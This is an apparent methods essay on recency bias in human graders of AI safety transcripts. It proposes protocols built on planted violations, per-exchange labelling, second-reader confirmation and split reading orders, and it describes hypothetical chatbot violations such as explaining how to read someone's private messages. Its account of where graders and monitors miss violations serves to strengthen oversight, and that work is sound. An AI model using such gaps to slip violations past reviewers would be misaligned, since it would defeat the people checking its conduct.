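Airports have long inserted fake threats into real security screening. Many use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate 600 of these images. About 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats placed in a bag.

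Officers might learn to look for the flaws instead of the threats, and graders could likewise learn to look for an abrupt change of subject instead of the unsafe exchange. The large gap between trays and bags suggests that evaluators should choose host conversations as carefully as the violations. Ivry and Watanabe told GPT-4o to keep the speaker's voice and the flow of the dialogue, and an evaluator could give human writers similar instructions.

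Even a harmless change can affect scores. When Ivry and Watanabe replaced the audio of one safe turn with a synthetic version of the same words, automated judges' safety scores rose slightly but consistently. The safe twins control for much of this effect because they contain the same inserted request. The team should still ask separate readers to guess which exchange it inserted. If they guess correctly more often when it comes last, an apparent recency effect could be due to the exchange seeming out of place.

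### Graders who come to expect violations

Half the transcripts in the first arm contain a violation, far more than in most grading queues. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people miss a larger share of targets when about 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They also raise fewer false alarms and look at fewer objects. An experiment with this many violations could therefore make graders unusually thorough and hide a recency effect that exists in their ordinary work.

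Adding 90 clean transcripts to each grader's 60 would reduce the share with violations from 50% to 20%. The second arm would need more of them, because all its transcripts contain violations. A better test would give groups of graders different shares of violating transcripts, such as 5% and 20%, and check whether the position effect changes.

It is hard to predict whether graders will raise more or fewer false alarms when unsafe transcripts are rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that when unethical requests became rare, people began to judge innocuous ones unethical. People searching images, by contrast, raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. Grading resembles both tasks in some ways, so the team needs to include safe twins at every share of unsafe transcripts it tests.

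### Planted transcripts in ordinary work

An evaluator can mix a few of these test transcripts into graders' normal queues instead of running a separate study. Each planted transcript has a known violation at a chosen place, so every verdict on it adds to the estimate of how often graders catch violations there. If 20 graders each read 50 transcripts a week and 4% of those are planted, they produce 40 such verdicts a week and reach the 435 needed for three positions in about 11 weeks. Evaluators can then remove the planted transcripts from real models' results and use the catch rates to correct those models' violation rates.

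However, planting violations changes how often graders catch them. Becker and colleagues found that adding trials with known targets raised detection of the other, rare targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, apparently because people came to think targets were more common. In another of their experiments, detection did not improve for a type of target that never appeared in the added trials. Catch rates from planted transcripts may therefore overstate how often graders catch the kinds of violation that the team never plants. Varying the violations and keeping the planted share low should reduce the problem, though a lower share means the data take longer to collect.

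### Context that changes the meaning

Moving an exchange can change its severity even if the wording stays the same. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller is more worrying after the user has mentioned wanting to die than at the start of a conversation. Subramanian and colleagues note more generally that a request can look harmless alone and become unsafe because of what came before. Before the experiment, a few experts should rate the severity of each inserted exchange in context at all three positions, and the team should drop any whose severity changes.

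An early violation can also change how a grader reads the rest of the transcript. A grader who has seen the model explain how to break into an email account may find a later answer about passwords sinister and fail the transcript for the wrong exchange, which would show up in the marks.

These precautions restrict the experiment to violations contained in a single exchange. It can't measure position effects for harm that builds up over many replies or depends on two steps far apart in the transcript, because moving any one exchange would destroy the violation.

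## Grading procedures that could reduce the effect

Correcting violation rates afterwards leaves individual verdicts wrong, so a team that finds a recency effect should also try to change how its graders work. Auditing researchers have tested several such changes, most of them meant to make people put more effort into evaluating the evidence.

### Asking people to justify their judgement

*Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability* (Kennedy, 1993) tested accountability, which means requiring people to justify their judgements to others. Kennedy's theory is that some biases, including recency, arise because people stop thinking once further effort no longer seems worthwhile. Accountability should reduce these biases by making careful thought more worthwhile. It should not help when a bias comes from what people know or remember, because it doesn't change that.

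Accountability eliminated the recency effect in MBA students, as the theory predicted. But professional auditors showed no recency effect even without accountability, so the experiment couldn't show whether it helps them. Kennedy conjectured that auditors are so used to being accountable for their work that they behave the same way in an experiment.

Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, give reason to doubt that conjecture. They asked 253 experienced auditors at a large firm in Germany how likely a struggling company was to survive the next twelve months. In one experiment, 161 auditors revised their estimate after each of four pieces of news, and their estimates moved 12.4 percentage points further upwards when the good news came last. In the other, 92 auditors received eight pieces of news and answered once at the end. The gap was still 11.7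 points, so asking for a single opinion at the end does not reliably prevent recency effects. The experiments also differed in the number and length of the items, so comparing the two gaps doesn't show which way of responding is better.

Koch and colleagues suggest that Kennedy's auditors showed no recency effect because their task was easy. Kennedy's task had eight items averaging 13 words and no background information, while Koch's had eight items averaging about 73 words, along with financial statements. Many exchanges in a transcript are even longer, so professional graders may not be immune to the effect.

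Writing things down is another way to make people go back over the evidence. Cushing and Ahlawat (1996) studied a documentation requirement in *Mitigation of Recency Bias in Audit Judgment*, and Koch and colleagues cite the result as support for the idea that effort reduces recency. In Ashton and Kennedy (2002), *Eliminating recency with self-review*, staff auditors showed a recency effect when judging whether a company would survive, and a simple review of their own work eliminated it. The review also made them less likely to choose an audit report that contradicted their own judgement. This is the most encouraging result for graders because the participants were professionals who showed the bias.

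Having to justify a judgement doesn't always improve it. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) taught people to make numerical judgements from several cues and had them justify their answers on randomly chosen trials. In two experiments, having to justify answers changed neither people's accuracy nor how they reached their judgements, although they were less confident on the trials they had to justify. The experiments didn't test recency, but they give a reason not to assume that people who must explain their judgements will reach them differently.

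The way graders justify a verdict can also affect it. *An examination of methods of improving audit judgment* (Chung, 1997) reports an experiment in which auditors wrote arguments for and against a position, and the order of writing produced a primacy effect. In another experiment, auditors argued against their own initial judgement, which made inaccurate judgements more accurate but accurate ones less so. Suppose 900 of 1,000 verdicts are right, and arguing against them reverses 20% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The team would correct 20 errors and create 45 new ones. Graders who are usually right should therefore recheck the transcript instead of arguing against their verdict.

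Telling graders that a reviewer may ask about their work requires little besides the reviewer's time, but it could make them defensive. If graders expect more blame for a missed violation than for a false alarm, they may start to fail borderline transcripts. The reviewer should therefore ask about passes and fails equally often.

### Labelling every exchange

A grader can also label each exchange as it comes, while software works out the verdict. The question at each exchange is whether this reply or action breaks the policy, and earlier exchanges stay available for context. Let vₖ be 1 if the grader labels exchange k a violation and 0 otherwise. The any-violation rule is then

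F = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

where F is 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass. One violation makes the whole product zero, and the order of the factors makes no difference. A charming final reply gets a label of 0 and can't offset a label of 1 at exchange 3.

This is risky because it closely resembles the step-by-step response that went with recency in Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors and in the auditors studied by Jensen and colleagues. If graders answer "Does the transcript pass so far?" after each exchange and their final answer becomes the verdict, the form records a running impression. A grader might answer "no" after a violation at exchange 3, become more lenient over the next twenty harmless exchanges, and answer "yes" at exchange 30. Graders should label only the current exchange each time, and the verdict should come from all the labels.

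Computing the verdict doesn't protect the labels from order effects. In Koch and colleagues' step-by-step experiment, the auditors who scored lower on a measure of scepticism raised their estimates by 30 points when two pieces of good news followed bad news, but by 22 points when the same good news came first. A mildly unsafe reply could similarly look harmless just after a shocking one. If the policy includes definitions and examples for each rule, graders can compare a reply with those and not just with the replies around it.

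Chatbot research offers some evidence that computed scores work about as well as direct ones. When Chu and colleagues averaged outside readers' scores for single turns, the averages matched the user's preference between dialogues 66.5% of the time. The readers' scores for whole dialogues matched it 64.6% of the time at first, and 69.0% after the readers met to agree on scores. The same readers matched the user's own score slightly more often for single turns (39%) than for whole dialogues (33%). Because the study measured satisfaction, for which averaging makes sense, it supports scoring turns separately more than it supports the any-violation rule.

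Labelling each reply takes little time when replies are short. Smith and colleagues needed 4.4 hours of work per chatbot to collect about 68 conversations in which workers marked all six replies and then rated the whole conversation. That is just under four minutes per conversation, including the time spent chatting. Labelling several hundred agent actions would take far longer, and tired graders might start clicking "no violation" automatically.

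### Harm that no single label shows

A grader who labels each exchange in isolation could miss harm that builds up in small steps or depends on two exchanges far apart.

Smith and colleagues found that some differences between chatbots show up more clearly when people judge single replies, and others when they judge whole conversations. They compared a chatbot trained on dialogue with one trained only on Reddit posts, whose replies often made little sense in context. When workers chose the more human-sounding reply at every turn, the dialogue-trained chatbot won 93% of conversations. When other people compared whole conversations, it won only 54%. But whole-conversation judgements were slightly better at separating two chatbots that differed only in size. When the same person gave both kinds of rating, combining them with the right weights detected differences between models faster than using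 either alone.

In safety grading, averaging the two kinds of judgement would let a good overall impression hide a violation. The grader should instead answer a separate question after labelling: "Do any exchanges that are acceptable on their own break the policy when taken together? If so, which ones?" A confirmed "yes" fails the transcript, while a "no" leaves the computed verdict unchanged.

Recency can still affect a grader's answer to a question about the whole conversation, because the answer depends on their overall view. Asking graders to cite exchange numbers helps a little, since they have to look for the earlier steps and a colleague can check them. The question also needs to be worded to exclude general disapproval, because one such as "Was the model responsible overall?" could lead graders to fail conversations that merely ended badly.

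### False alarms under the any-violation rule

Labelling every exchange gives the grader many more chances to be wrong. If a grader mistakenly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, and each mistake is independent, the chance of failing a clean 30-exchange transcript is

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%

For a run of 300 actions, the figure is 95%. A model that takes longer to finish its tasks would therefore look less safe even if it never broke the policy.

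The simplest remedy is to have a second person judge each flagged exchange, without knowing why it was flagged or by whom, and to count only the flags that person confirms. If the second reader also errs on 1% of harmless exchanges, independently of the first, a false flag survives with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The chance of failing a clean 30-exchange transcript becomes

1 − 0.9999³⁰ = 0.3%

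In a hypothetical set of 1,000 transcripts, 50 contain one violation each, and each reader recognises a violation 90% of the time. With a single reader, about 247 clean transcripts fail and the measured violation rate is 29%, although the true rate is 5%. With confirmation, about three clean transcripts fail and the measured rate is 4.3%.

That estimate is slightly low because the second reader also rejects some real violations. The chance of catching one falls from 90% to 81%. Adding another first-stage reader recovers most of the loss:

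| Procedure | Chance of catching a violation | Clean 30-exchange transcripts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 90% | 26% |
| Two readers, and either can fail the transcript | 99% | 45% |
| One reader flags, another confirms | 81% | 0.3% |
| Two readers flag, a third confirms | 89% | 0.6% |

The error rate may be higher than 1% per exchange. Ivry and Watanabe's raters marked 15.3% of safe dialogues as unsafe. Spread over six or seven turns, that is about 2.5% per turn, although the raters gave one verdict per dialogue. At 2.5%, a single reader would fail 53% of clean 30-exchange transcripts, and confirmation would reduce this to just under 2%.

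The assumption that the two readers make mistakes independently is more doubtful. People tend to misjudge the same ambiguous replies, so a second reader will confirm more than 1% of the first reader's mistakes. If the second reader confirmed 30% of them, 8.6% of clean transcripts would still fail. Mixing a few unflagged exchanges with the flagged ones stops the second reader from assuming that someone has already found a problem, but it doesn't clarify an ambiguous policy.

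### Quoting the exchange that justifies a verdict

Some evaluators may prefer to keep a single verdict and ask graders to support it. To fail a transcript, the grader copies the offending passage and names the rule it breaks. This takes about a minute and lets a reviewer check the fail by going straight to the passage. It also discourages graders from failing a transcript because of a vague bad feeling about the ending.

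However, the typical recency error in safety grading is a mistaken pass, and requiring graders to quote evidence for a fail doesn't help a grader who has missed an early violation. The requirement could even make such errors more common, because passing a transcript becomes less work than failing it. Requiring evidence for passes as well removes that incentive. To pass a 30-exchange transcript, a grader could quote the most questionable reply from each block of ten exchanges, which means looking back at the beginning and the middle. This extends the idea behind documentation and self-review, but those experiments tested auditors judging companies, so the effect on graders is a guess.

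A reviewer who sees a sentence in isolation may also mistake a quotation or fiction for advice, so the software should display the surrounding exchanges.

### A provisional verdict before the last exchange

The software can hide exchange 30 until the grader has given a verdict on the first 29. Under the any-violation rule, the last exchange can change a pass to a fail but not the reverse, so the software could reject any change from fail to pass.

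Without that restriction, the procedure is unlikely to help, since early opinions did not reduce recency effects in Engel and colleagues' experiments or among the Polish judges and lawyers. A provisional verdict is also an opinion about the whole transcript so far, which graders should avoid giving while they read. Such a verdict also limits the influence of only the final exchange, although the recency effect may extend to the last five or ten.

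A strict lock can also preserve a mistake. Suppose an agent appears to delete a customer's files at exchange 12, and the last exchange shows that the files were dummies created for the test. The grader then needs a way to withdraw the fail. A reasonable compromise is to allow the change only if the grader returns to exchange 12, relabels it and gives a reason other than a later apology from the agent.

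The provisional verdict is more useful as a measurement. If many graders try to change a fail to a pass after seeing a polite ending, the team has direct evidence that endings sway them. The provisional verdict adds only one question, so a team could use it on a sample of transcripts without making it part of everyday grading.

### Two readers with different reading orders

If everyone reads from start to finish, adding readers doesn't remove the bias, because they all reach the same exchanges last. One reader could instead read exchanges 16 to 30 before exchanges 1 to 15, so that the early exchanges are the most recent for that reader.

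Suppose a reader catches 75% of violations in the half read first and 95% in the half read last. If the two readers' misses are independent, the chance that at least one of them catches a violation is:

| Reading orders | Violation in exchanges 1–15 | Violation in exchanges 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both start at exchange 1 | 93.8% | 99.8% |
| One starts at exchange 1, the other at 16 | 98.8% | 98.8% |

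The total number of violations caught rises a little, but the main benefit is that the catch rate no longer depends on which half contains the violation. This would also hold if readers showed a primacy effect, so the team doesn't need to know the direction of the bias. The method has this benefit only if a flag from either reader counts. If the readers average their impressions or vote, an early violation that only one of them noticed can still be left out of the final grade.

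This procedure requires a second full reading. The reader who starts in the middle also lacks context and may misjudge a reply at exchange 18 that depends on something the user said at exchange 5. That reader should see the task description and opening message first, and should be able to revise labels after reading the first half. Reading every exchange in reverse would be far worse, because the reader would see each reply before the message it answers.

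Experiments with groups of auditors support using more than one reader, although the groups discussed the case and didn't rely on different reading orders. In Ahlawat and Fogarty (2003), *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments*, experienced auditors showed recency when they judged a company alone, but the effect was no longer important when they judged in groups. Chung found that groups and individuals weighted the evidence on a company's prospects equally well, but groups identified more of it, both favourable and unfavourable. This suggests that much of a group's advantage comes from noticing more, and that readers can get the same advantage by pooling separate labels without meeting.

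Group discussion can fail to correct recency effects when everyone has seen the same material in the same order. Rambing, Utami and Kristianti (2019), in *Analyzing the recency effects on long series audit information*, gave 81 accounting students a long series of evidence about a company's controls and then put them in groups of four or five. Discussion improved their decisions when they had received the evidence one piece at a time, but it did not correct recency when they had received it all together, with the positive evidence before the negative. This failure is relevant to graders because they also have the complete transcript available. The improvements are hard to attribute to discussion alone, because the researchers compared each student's decisions before and after it, and a second look may have helped.

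Requiring readers to agree, or taking a majority vote, can also discard a correct score. When two of Chu and colleagues' three outside readers gave one score and the third gave another, the user's own score matched the pair in 48% of dialogues and the lone reader in 37%. Having an experienced annotator read everyone's written reasons and then decide came closer to users' scores than group discussion did, and cost much less. A safety team could similarly send every disputed flag to one reviewer.

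### A pause before judging

Waiting between reading a transcript and grading it makes the last exchange less fresh, and Miller and Campbell found recency only when people judged without a delay. Waiting a week is impractical for grading, but a short pause could still reduce the effect somewhat if recency depends on the relative ages of memories.

Waiting before deciding on a grade should remove much of the last exchange's advantage, although some may remain. For example, if a grader spends 40 seconds on each of 30 exchanges and decides 40 seconds after finishing the last, they finished the first exchange 30 times as long ago as the last. Waiting ten minutes instead reduces that ratio to about three.

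A pause reduces the recency effect by letting the grader's memory of the ending fade. It doesn't improve their memory of the beginning, so a grader who missed or forgot a violation at exchange 3 will still be unaware of it after a break, and may have forgotten other details as well. The grader should therefore look at the transcript again after the break. Reading another transcript during the break may also affect the judgement.

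Graders don't need to pause for the labels, because they enter each one while the exchange is on the screen. A pause makes more sense for the separate question about the whole transcript.

### Automated flags with a human decision

An automated judge can mark suspicious passages and leave a person to decide whether each one breaks the policy. For a run with hundreds of actions, this may be the only practical way to keep people involved. The order in which the person and the judge work matters a great deal.

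If the person looks only at flagged passages, the procedure can't catch anything the judge missed, and it keeps the judge's position bias. Take a judge that flags 95% of early violations and 75% of late ones, and a person who catches 75% of early violations and 95% of late ones when reading alone. Assume that their misses are independent and that the person accepts 95% of correct flags:

| Procedure | Early violations caught | Late violations caught |
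|---|---|---|
| Person reads alone | 75% | 95% |
| Person checks only the judge's flags | 90% | 71% |
| Person labels everything, then checks the remaining flags | 98% | 99% |

The two biases cancel in the last row because they run in opposite directions. If the judge also favoured late violations, a gap would remain, but the flags would still catch some violations the person missed.

Having graders label everything before they see the judge's flags removes most of the time saving, so teams will be tempted to show the flags from the start. Graders might then skim the passages between flags, or accept a flag because they trust the judge. When a run is too long to read in full, the team can give graders a random sample of unflagged passages from every part of the run, along with the flagged ones. The team can use the graders' labels on the unflagged passages to estimate how much the judge misses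 at each stage of the run.

Flags also create work, because someone has to reject the false ones. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless exchanges, a 30-exchange transcript with no harmful exchanges will contain 1.5 false flags on average.

### A protocol for one 30-exchange transcript

The protocol below combines these procedures. Two readers (A and B) look for violations separately, a reviewer (C) decides on each one, and software computes the verdict. All three people have the same written policy. "Tested" means that researchers have tried something similar on students, auditors or mock jurors, but not on safety graders. "Inferred" means that the step follows from related evidence or from the calculations above.

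| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B learn that C may ask them to explain any label, whether or not it reports a violation. | Tested: accountability removed recency in MBA students, but the auditors had none to remove |
| 2 | A reads exchanges 1 to 30 and labels each one "violation", "no violation" or "unsure". The form doesn't ask about the transcript as a whole. | Inferred |
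| 3 | B does the same, starting with exchanges 16 to 30 and then reading 1 to 15. B can't see A's labels. | Inferred |
| 4 | For each "violation" or "unsure" label, the reader quotes the passage and names the rule. | Inferred from the work on documentation |
| 5 | Each reader goes back through the transcript and corrects any labels that now look wrong. | Tested: self-review removed recency in staff auditors |
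| 6 | The software pools the readers' flags and adds any from an automated judge. | Inferred |
| 7 | C decides on each flagged exchange in context, mixed with several unflagged ones, without knowing who or what flagged it. | Inferred |
| 8 | After a ten-minute break, A and B each say whether exchanges that are acceptable alone break the policy together, and list them. C checks every "yes". | Delay tested on mock jurors with a one-week gap; the question is inferred |
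| 9 | The software fails the transcript if C has confirmed any violation in step 7 or step 8. | Follows from the any-violation rule |

Suppose a chatbot spends most of a transcript helping someone plan a small business. At exchange 4 it explains how to read a partner's private messages without permission, and at exchange 30 it ends with a warm remark about trust. Grader A misses exchange 4 but flags blunt advice at exchange 22. Grader B, who reads the first half of the transcript last, flags exchange 4. The automated judge flags exchanges 4 and 9.

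C sees exchanges 4, 9 and 22 along with three that nobody flagged, and confirms a violation only in exchange 4. Neither A nor B finds any harm spread across several exchanges, so the transcript fails because of exchange 4 alone. The closing remark gets the label "no violation" and doesn't otherwise affect the verdict. If C had seen only A's flag, the transcript would have passed.

With the error rates used earlier, including a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless exchanges, steps 2 to 7 would fail about 2% of clean transcripts. Without the automated flags, they would fail 0.6%. The whole-transcript question would cause some more clean transcripts to fail.

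At 40 seconds an exchange, A and B each need 20 minutes for labelling. If they each spend five minutes on self-review and three on the final question, and C spends ten minutes on decisions, the protocol takes a little over an hour of work, about three times as long as one careful reading. A team with less time could drop B and the automated judge and have C confirm A's flags, which would keep false alarms low but miss more violations. The team could use planted transcripts to measure how many more violations it misses and whether most of them occur early in the transcript.
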